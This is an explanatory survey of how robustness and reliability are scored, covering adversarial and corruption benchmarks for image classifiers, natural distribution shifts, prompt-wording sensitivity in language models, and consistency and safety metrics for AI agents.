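Papers on robustness often present tiny changes as a security threat. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attacks in which the changes would have to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate cropping or a wide border. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A vandal can make self-driving cars miss a stop sign by knocking it over, whatever model the cars use.

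The standard test also requires the attacker to alter a randomly chosen picture, but many real attackers can choose their own. Their simplest strategy is to submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It works better against most defended models than against undefended ones, because defended models make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, it would succeed about once in 16 tries against the top model on RobustBench and once in 200 against the most accurate undefended model.

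Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its budget of 0.3. They let the attacker change only the background, by any amount, so that the digit stayed easy to read. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six tries. The model's score measured its resistance to small perturbations, which few attackers would choose, so a defender who relied on it would have been exposed to an attack simple enough for a child to carry out.

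Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) agree in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that tests using small changes are a poor match for real threats, but they give two reasons to study robustness that don't depend on an attacker. The first is to find rare failures. A million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion, while a search for the worst case may find it directly. The second is to compare machines with people. A model can beat people on ordinary pictures but do no better than guessing after changes that would hardly affect people's judgement. This suggests that it classifies pictures in a fundamentally different way, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

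They also defend the ℓp budget because it is precise enough for others to check a claim against it. They argue that a model that fails the test would almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, though passing doesn't show that it would resist them. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise treat ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They see no reason to give up this crude measure of distance when nobody can write down a formula for similarity of meaning.

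This inference is sound when the attacker controls the exact numbers the model receives, as someone uploading an image file does, because anyone who can make large changes to those numbers can also make small ones. The inference is weaker for a road sign. A vandal can't set individual pixels in a car's camera, and a model that fails on precise digital changes might still be hard to fool with paint.

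Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, but in a note within the first he disagrees with part of its argument. Gilmer and colleagues say that a defense that increases ordinary errors should count as making a system less secure. Goodfellow replies that it also matters whether an attacker can find an error easily and repeat it at will. He and his co-authors agree that he had helped introduce the small-change test as a toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to harder ones, and that by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to.

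The small-change test is more useful as a test of perception when a model fails it than when a model passes. People rarely change their answer at 8/255, so a model that changes its answer on a quarter of the pictures is using something that people don't. A model that never changed its answer would be harder to interpret, because it ought to change its answer on some of the pictures.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

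Defended models usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than undefended ones. One explanation, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) traces to Tsipras and colleagues and to Ilyas and colleagues, is that some useful clues are easy to tamper with. Suppose every picture contains one strong clue that is right 90% of the time and that no allowed change can reverse. Each picture also contains thousands of faint clues that together are right 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all at once. The most accurate model relies on the faint clues and scores 99% on unaltered pictures but close to zero under attack. The most robust model uses the strong clue and scores 90% on both. More training data would not help, because the new pictures would contain the same kinds of clues.

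Mangal and colleagues argue that real data need not be like this. If pictures with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them don't overlap. A classifier that gives everything in a ball the label of the picture at its center would then be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Drawing on work by Yang and colleagues, they consider this separation a mild and realistic assumption. The two arguments are compatible, since in the example with faint clues an attacker can move a picture into the other class's region. The disagreement is about which case real photographs resemble.

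A proof that such a classifier exists does not show how to train it, and so far hardly anyone has. Bunzel compared 184 defended models with undefended ones of the same or similar design. The defended models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. A defended model did better in only two comparisons, by 0.4 points each, and both comparisons are weak. The CIFAR-10 one used an undefended model of only similar design, and the ImageNet one may have used an undefended model trained with an older recipe, which Bunzel preferred to improved versions.

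Some of the loss in accuracy does seem to come from the training method. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the training pictures whose classification an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Adversarial training normally attacks these as hard as all the others. When the researchers used only a tenth of the budget on them, the model became more accurate on unaltered pictures and its robustness hardly changed. Weakening the attacks on the remaining pictures instead made the model much less robust. The training method they built on this finding achieved a better balance between accuracy and robustness than 14 earlier methods on three small-image datasets. Because these comparisons were among defended models, they show that the current loss in accuracy is larger than necessary, but not whether it can be eliminated.

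If the perturbation budget is large enough, resistance to perturbations must conflict with human judgement in some cases. With a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, for example, many images can be altered enough that people read them as a different digit. A model that gives the same answer for the original and every allowed alteration must then disagree with people on at least one of them.

Someone who has to choose a model today can work out what the trade is worth. Goodfellow recommends weighting the two scores by how often an attacker is likely to be present. If *a* is accuracy on unaltered pictures, *r* is robust accuracy and *q* is the share of inputs that come from an attacker, the expected accuracy is

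$$(1-q)\,a + q\,r.$$

By this measure, RobustBench's top-ranked model is a better choice than the undefended model on the same leaderboard if more than about 1.5% of inputs are attacks. Compared with the most accurate undefended model, the threshold rises to about 7.3%, assuming that attacks would reduce that model's accuracy to zero. Both thresholds assume that all errors are equally bad and that attackers keep their changes within 8/255. If Gilmer and colleagues are right, most attackers have no reason to stay within that limit.

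## How is resistance to noise and changed conditions scored?

Average-case robustness, which matters more to a clinic than the worst case, is the accuracy a system keeps across ordinary changes such as blur or poor light. Common changes count more than rare ones. With *c* for a kind of change and *w_c* for the share of inputs it affects,

$$\text{average-case robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c} w_c\,\mathbf{1}[f(c(x_i))=y_i].$$

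*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to ordinary damage in essentially this way. The makers of a general test can't know how often each buyer's camera will produce each kind of bad picture, so they have to choose which changes to test and how much weight to give each one.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich created the benchmark ImageNet-C by writing programs that damage ImageNet's validation pictures in 15 ways, which they call corruptions. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every picture appears in 75 damaged versions.

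| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Developers are asked not to train on the corruptions used in the test. Earlier research had found that training a network on one kind of blur did not prepare it for other kinds, so a model trained on the test's corruptions would look more robust than it was.

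Some corruptions are harder than others, and the scoring adjusts for this by comparing each model with AlexNet, the 2012 network. If *E* is the share of pictures a model gets wrong at severity *s*, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Suppose the error rates in fog were as follows:

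| | Undamaged | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 60% | 66% | 74% | 80% | 90% | 370 |
| New model | 24% | 34% | 42% | 52% | 62% | 80% | 270 |

The new model's corruption error is 270/370, or 73%, but it also makes fewer mistakes on undamaged pictures. To account for this, the relative corruption error subtracts each model's undamaged error rate at each of the five levels before dividing. AlexNet's errors rise by 370 − 5 × 44 = 150 and the new model's by 270 − 5 × 24 = 150, so the relative corruption error is 100%. Fog reduces both models' accuracy by the same amount, and the new model does better in fog only because it started out better.

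The real results were similar. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks. Some designs did improve robustness, such as DenseNet-121, which had an mCE of 73.4% and a relative mCE of 92.8%. It made slightly more mistakes than ResNet-50 on undamaged pictures but fewer on damaged ones.

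### What the average takes for granted

According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, improvements on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains" because the corruptions are numerous and diverse. This assumes that the 15 corruptions are representative of those a system will encounter. For a skin clinic, a fifth of the score would come from snow, frost and fog, and none from images where a hair lies across the mole.

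The mCE also gives every corruption the same weight. A model that classifies grainy pictures well gets credit three times, because the list has three kinds of noise. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adds another weighting as a side effect. If AlexNet got 90% of noisy pictures wrong and 60% of overly bright ones, a one-point improvement on bright pictures would lower the mCE one and a half times as much as the same improvement on noisy ones.

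An average can hide a bad result on a single corruption. SqueezeNet, a small network, had an mCE of 104.4%, only slightly worse than AlexNet's, but it made 34% more errors than AlexNet on JPEG-compressed pictures. This weakness would affect a phone app that compresses every photograph before sending it.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability instead of accuracy. It shows a model short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, and counts how often the model's answer changes. ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighboring frames 15.6% of the time when the picture was gradually rescaled. The count uses no labels, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout gets a perfect score. Other researchers had already broken one defense against deliberate attacks, but it still reduced such changes by 41% on a smaller version of the test. A method that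 fails against an attacker can therefore still be useful against ordinary variation.

### Which model is more robust?

A shift in test conditions is synthetic if a program alters the pictures, for example by adding fog, and natural if the pictures are unmodified but were taken or collected under different conditions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses two imaginary models to show why robustness to either kind is hard to score. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% under changed conditions, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it lost only 5 points, while the second lost 14.

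A buyer choosing between these two should still take the second, which is more accurate in both conditions. The first is more interesting to a researcher, because whatever limited its loss to 5 points might also limit the loss of a more accurate model.

The size of the drop is only a rough guide, since ordinary models of different accuracy also lose different amounts. Effective robustness compares a model with what one would expect from its ordinary accuracy. Let acc₁ be accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ accuracy after the shift. Taori and colleagues fit a curve β through the results of models trained without any special robustness method, and define

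$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

The straight line for ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test, is one example of β. It predicts 68.6% accuracy on that test for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 79.7% for one with 90%. If the first model scored 75% and the second 76%, their effective robustness would be +6.4 and −3.7 points. On a harsher shift, where models with 90% ordinary accuracy usually fell to 70%, the same score of 76% would give the second model +6 points. Effective robustness therefore depends on the shift and the comparison models as well as the model itself.

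Relative robustness is simpler. It compares a model *f′*, trained with some robustness method, with the same model *f* trained without it:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f).$$

The next table shows both measures for hypothetical changes to a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68.6%, again using the ImageNetV2 line.

| Change to the model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
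|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 68.6% | 0 | – |
| Better training in general | 84% | 73.0% | 0 | +4.4 |
| A costly defense | 60% | 52.0% | +5.6 | −16.6 |
| A useful defense | 80% | 72.0% | +3.4 | +3.4 |

If only effective robustness were reported, a defense could score well despite lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted test data. Better training would seem to make a model robust if only relative robustness were reported, even when accuracy on the shifted data had risen only as much as the gain on the original data predicts.

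Real defenses can also have positive effective robustness and still lower a model's score. Taori and colleagues tested models on video, scoring each model on its worst frame among neighboring frames that look nearly the same to a person. On one of the two video tests, models trained to resist small attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models among them scored an average of 8.5 points lower than a ResNet-50 without the defense.

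### What 204 models showed

In 2020, Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Four of the tests used pictures collected separately from ImageNet: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects photographed in varied scenes) and two sets of single video frames. Among models that used no robustness method, accuracy on the standard ImageNet test accounted for between 83% and nearly 100% of the variation in accuracy on these four tests. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same strong relationship in satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. The relationship was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals.

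Robustness to synthetic damage transferred poorly to natural shifts. Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For small adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. ImageNetV2 is a severe test of this transfer because ordinary accuracy explains almost all the variation in its scores, leaving little effective robustness to predict, but the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

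Robustness to synthetic changes did sometimes transfer to natural ones. A method that trains on synthetically altered pictures had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted natural robustness better than robustness to most other corruptions, but training on these two corruptions produced little natural robustness.

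Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, the best such model lost 7.5 points of accuracy, compared with the 8.6 an ordinary model would have lost. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while another, trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google, had −0.2. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. Less data lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so quantity alone does not seem to explain the gains. Variety is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test its effect separately.

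How test pictures are chosen can also disrupt the usual linear relationship between accuracy on a standard test and accuracy on a changed one. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but for the stronger models that followed, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

### A better list of corruptions

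Natural test sets take a lot of work to build because someone has to find and label new pictures. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) therefore looked for a list of synthetic corruptions that predicts natural robustness better than ImageNet-C does.

In one study, researchers measured how much each pair of 40 image corruptions overlapped. Two corruptions overlap if training on one makes a model more robust to the other. Grouping corruptions with similar patterns of overlap gave six categories: blurs, spatial changes, lighting, color, fine-grained artifacts and a mixed group. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions in the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions in different categories. This is direct evidence against giving every corruption equal weight, since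 a list full of similar corruptions mostly measures the same thing repeatedly.

Laugros and colleagues then generated thousands of random lists of corruptions and checked how well each list predicted the models' loss of accuracy on five natural test sets. Lists predicted this loss better if they covered more categories, drew equally from each and contained more corruptions. The best kind had three corruptions from each of the six categories.

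| Natural test set | Correlation with ImageNet-C | Correlation with the balanced lists |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.748 |

The balanced lists were better predictors than ImageNet-C for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the drawings, and about as good for ObjectNet, but ImageNet-C was better for ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues could not explain that exception. The average gain of 0.046 is small for a comparison based on 21 models, since a single correlation of about 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.1 at that sample size.

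These correlations look much stronger than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues reported, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which does not remove the influence of ordinary accuracy. They checked that their models had comparable ordinary accuracy. But the models ranged from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, so some of the correlation may still come from better models doing better on everything.

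### Models trained on the web

All of this research assumed that fog or pixelation would be unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet. Newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, many of them already blurred or compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions are easy to find in LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may now mean that a model was trained on similar corruptions, so it is weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar ones.

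A clinic worried about blur benefits from a model that handles blur well, even if it does so only because it saw a lot of blur in training. But the clinic can't conclude from the same robustness score that the model will cope with a fault that rarely appears on the web.

Li and colleagues built a new test from six distortions that they expected to be rare online, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and had 19 people classify the same kinds of pictures in a laboratory. Models that scored nearly the same on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new test. The best model roughly matched the best person on three distortions and did far better on the other three, whereas a few years earlier people had easily beaten models on distorted pictures.

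The comparison somewhat favors the models, because people had only 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and the best of dozens of models was compared with the best of 19 people. More artificial distortions are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, but users are also less likely to encounter them. LAION-C is therefore better evidence of how models respond to unfamiliar pictures than of how they would perform in a particular clinic.

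Natural tests have a similar problem. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the standard ones are too easy for large models such as CLIP, possibly because the captioned web pictures they were trained on included the test pictures. If so, the test conditions may not be new to these models.

Ordinary accuracy still explains much of the apparent progress in robustness. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which makes pictures gradually harder, larger models lost less accuracy. But within one family of models, the correlation between size and accuracy on the harder pictures was −0.36 after removing the effect of ordinary accuracy. Size seems to have helped only by making the models more accurate in general. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) also removes this effect when comparing language models, because otherwise a correlation between two tests under changed conditions might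 only show that better models do better on both.

Fine-tuning a large model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, often raises its accuracy on similar examples but lowers it under other conditions. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes a remedy that Wortsman and colleagues tried on CLIP. They mixed the model's internal numbers from before fine-tuning, θ₀, with those from afterwards, θ₁, using the formula (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α between 0 and 1. This gave a better balance between accuracy on the new task and accuracy under changed conditions. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model on its own scans should therefore test it again on scans from elsewhere, because its earlier scores may no longer apply.

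### When higher accuracy goes with worse results

A buyer cannot rely on ordinary accuracy alone to choose a model for changed conditions, because some clues are useful only where the training data came from. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to recognize cows by the grass around them. This model could still score well on new photographs of cows on grass, even if they came from another country. To expose the problem, a test would have to include cows on other backgrounds, such as sand.

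Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out the conditions a shift must meet to reveal that a model relies on such clues. When a test meets them, the usual positive relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy disappears. Most of the leading tests they examined still showed that relationship, so a good score on them is weak evidence about whether a model would fail when a misleading clue changes. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that mislabeled data combined with irrelevant features of the input can be enough to reverse the relationship.

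Ordinary and shifted accuracy can also be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated on many of its items. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, ordinary and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. A program then searched for X-rays on which the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse, and found a subset of 55,000, 77% of the test set, where the correlation was −0.60. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on about a sixth of the pictures.

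Both results can be true because the average combines two groups of X-rays with opposite trends. If a better model's accuracy were 1 point lower on 77% of the X-rays but 3 points higher overall, it would have to be more than 16 points higher on the remaining 23%.

Searching tens of thousands of pictures could turn up a negative relationship by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues calculated the correlations on models that had played no part in choosing the subsets. When those models also had different designs, the relationship was weaker but still negative. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive relationship, and the pictures that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative relationship. The size of the effect varied widely across tests. On one that moves from photographs and paintings to sketches, only about 6% of the pictures showed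 a clear reversal.

Identifying the affected patients in advance is harder. One category of disease in the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the chosen X-rays and 61% of the full set, which is too small a difference to pick those patients out. The overall average is still the right figure for predicting the total number of mistakes at a hospital whose patients resemble the test set, but it is a poor guide if they mostly resemble the chosen subset.

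Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the test with vision-language models that had received no special training for these tasks. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the chosen subsets now rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because both sets of pictures may have been equally new to the models, or the models may have seen both in training.

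The relationship could also help a hospital estimate a model's accuracy on its own patients before it has their diagnoses. Baek and colleagues found that when shifted accuracy follows ordinary accuracy along a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so the hospital could use it to estimate accuracy. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement stops tracking accuracy when models rely on misleading clues. The agreement curve then lies above the accuracy curve, so the hospital's estimate would be too high. For example, two models that both rely on grass to recognize cows will agree about a cow on sand and both be wrong.

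## How are robustness and reliability scored for language models and agents?

A picture is a list of numbers, so testers can cap the size of a change to it. Text has no natural measure of how large a change is. Adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, while a complete rewording may leave the answer the same. Language models' outputs are also harder to score. Most image classifiers give the same picture the same label every time, but a language model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly a minute later. AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks through actions such as searching the web or changing a booking, make mistakes that vary widely in severity. If one agent puts a file in the wrong folder and another deletes it, plain accuracy counts each as one failed task.

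### Changing the words but not the question

To test robustness, researchers write several versions of a prompt (the text a model receives) that should all have the same answer and compare the model's scores on them. An early method by Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting, such as capital letters and spacing. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), this moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. Changes this large are not typical, since the median spread for GPT-3.5 over 53 tasks was 6.4 points. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased prompts for 20 models on 39 tasks, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that this changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

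The spread is a model's best accuracy over all the versions minus its worst. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the spreads of ten models and finds that a model's size is a poor predictor of its spread. On SST-2, a test of telling favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones, Phi-4-mini had a spread of 8 points and Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice as large, had a spread of 50. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a spread of 92 points, so its worst accuracy was below 10%. A model that couldn't understand the reviews would still get about half of them right by guessing, so this one was probably mixing up the labels or answering in a form that the grading program couldn't read.

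Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that grading explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual automatic scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each reply matched the right answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On a mathematics test whose grading program recognizes equivalent expressions, the two ways of scoring were about equally stable.

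A model's average score can stay stable across prompt templates even when the correctness of its individual answers changes. When people graded a sample of Gemma-2's replies to GPQA Diamond, the result was the same under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions. Hua and colleagues read their human grading as further evidence that templates matter little. That is a fair conclusion about the average score, but for someone asking just one of these questions, there was a nearly even chance that the template would determine whether the answer was correct.

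*The Wording Effect* (2026) measures this question by question, counting a question as correct in the worst case only if the model gets it right under every phrasing. This is robust accuracy as the first section defined it, with a list of phrasings in place of the altered pictures. Microsoft's Phi-4 has a reported score of 93.4% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, but its worst-case accuracy was 38.2%. It got 99.2% of the questions right under at least one phrasing. The gap between worst-case accuracy and accuracy under at least one phrasing averaged 74.7 points over eight models and three benchmarks.

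The gap between average and worst-case accuracy depends heavily on how many phrasings of each question the testers try. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each phrasing correctly, it would get every phrasing right for about 90% of questions with two phrasings each, but for only about 36% with 20. Worst-case scores are therefore not comparable between tests that use different numbers of phrasings.

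### Typos and newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. It made four kinds of changes to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change, it recorded how many points of accuracy each model lost in the most damaging case. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen-32b | Llama 3.1-8b |
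|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Special characters before and after the text | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by no more than 1.2 points, which fits what Hua and colleagues found. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions easier by tidying up their language. Typos and similar damage lowered every model's score by at least 6 points. Romanou and colleagues checked samples of the altered questions with a language model and, for the riskiest changes, three experts, and found that 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be more robust in its normal setting.

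Making a single kind of change to the questions altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. Many published leads are therefore so small that a few typos would erase them, even when they are statistically significant on the original questions.

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

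*V*(item) comes from some questions being harder for the model than others, and *V*(prompt) comes from the model getting the same question right in one version and wrong in another. Brittleness is the share of the total that comes from *V*(prompt), and for some models it reached about half. Each version ran only once, so this share also includes any answers that would have changed if the same wording had been run again.

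This share can mislead when accuracy is high. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right and fails each of the other 20 in one version out of ten. Its accuracy is 98%, but its brittleness is 92% because its few errors depend on the wording. Another model always gets 50 right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the remaining 20 right in half the versions. Its accuracy is 60% and its brittleness is only 21%, although its answers change far more often. A buyer needs to see the accuracy, the worst case and the number of versions together. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact template, the number of variants and the rule for combining them.

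### Running the same task again

An agent's result can change even when the prompt doesn't. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 70%. The steady agent always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 30. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of solving any task each time it tries. Over five independent runs, their results would look like this:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
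|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 70% | 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% |
| Tasks solved in at least one run | 70% | 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8% |

A company could give the steady agent only the tasks it can do and leave the rest to staff, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the erratic agent, which has no fixed set of tasks it can reliably do. The erratic agent would still be the better choice if someone could easily check each result and rerun the task when it fails, as programmers do when they have good automatic tests.

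*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) turns this difference into a score called outcome consistency. A task that the agent solves in a share *s* of its runs scores (2*s* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. A task solved in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The steady agent scores 1, and the erratic agent would average 0.33 over five runs. Even an agent whose success depended on a coin toss would average 0.2, because five tosses often come out lopsided by chance.

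The formula for outcome consistency in the study's first version gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's data, explains the error and the correction. Outcome consistency figures from before the correction are too low.

An agent can also score well on outcome consistency by failing every time. GAIA tests agents on research questions that require browsing the web and working with files. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent solved 12.9% of the tasks and the most accurate solved 79.2%, yet both had an outcome consistency of 0.84. The score is useful for choosing between agents of similar accuracy, but not between these two.

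### Twelve measures of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of the study's twelve metrics, which Rabanser and colleagues based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs agree on success or failure |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
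| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and effort vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of normal accuracy kept when tools fail |
| | Environment | Share kept when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompt | Share kept when the instructions are paraphrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
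| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the broken rules are |

The first version of the study covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The final version covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 tasks and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24.

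Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy on the two tests combined ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Part of this contrast comes from the scales. No agent scored below 0.84 for robustness, so that third of the average had little room to rise. But higher accuracy can by itself raise the predictability score. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence gets 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.84 if it is 80%. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% and scored 0.84 for predictability, hardly more than it would have got by reporting 80% confidence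 every time.

The separate metrics are more informative than the average. Agents handled failing tools well but often did worse when an instruction was paraphrased. On GAIA, some agents lost more than a quarter of their accuracy after paraphrasing, much more than most models lost on Brittlebench's multiple-choice questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that interprets an open-ended request slightly differently may start a different search, and that each later step then takes it further from the answer. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

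The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were clearly more accurate than earlier ones. Reliability again improved more slowly, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. Most of the difference is in consistency, which is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The tracker has no results for anything released after mid-2026, so it is unclear whether the pattern still holds.

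### How bad the failures are

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. A language model reads the record of each task, looks for broken rules and grades them. Low severity has a weight of 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1. The safety score is then

$$1 - \text{share of tasks with a violation} \times \text{average severity}.$$

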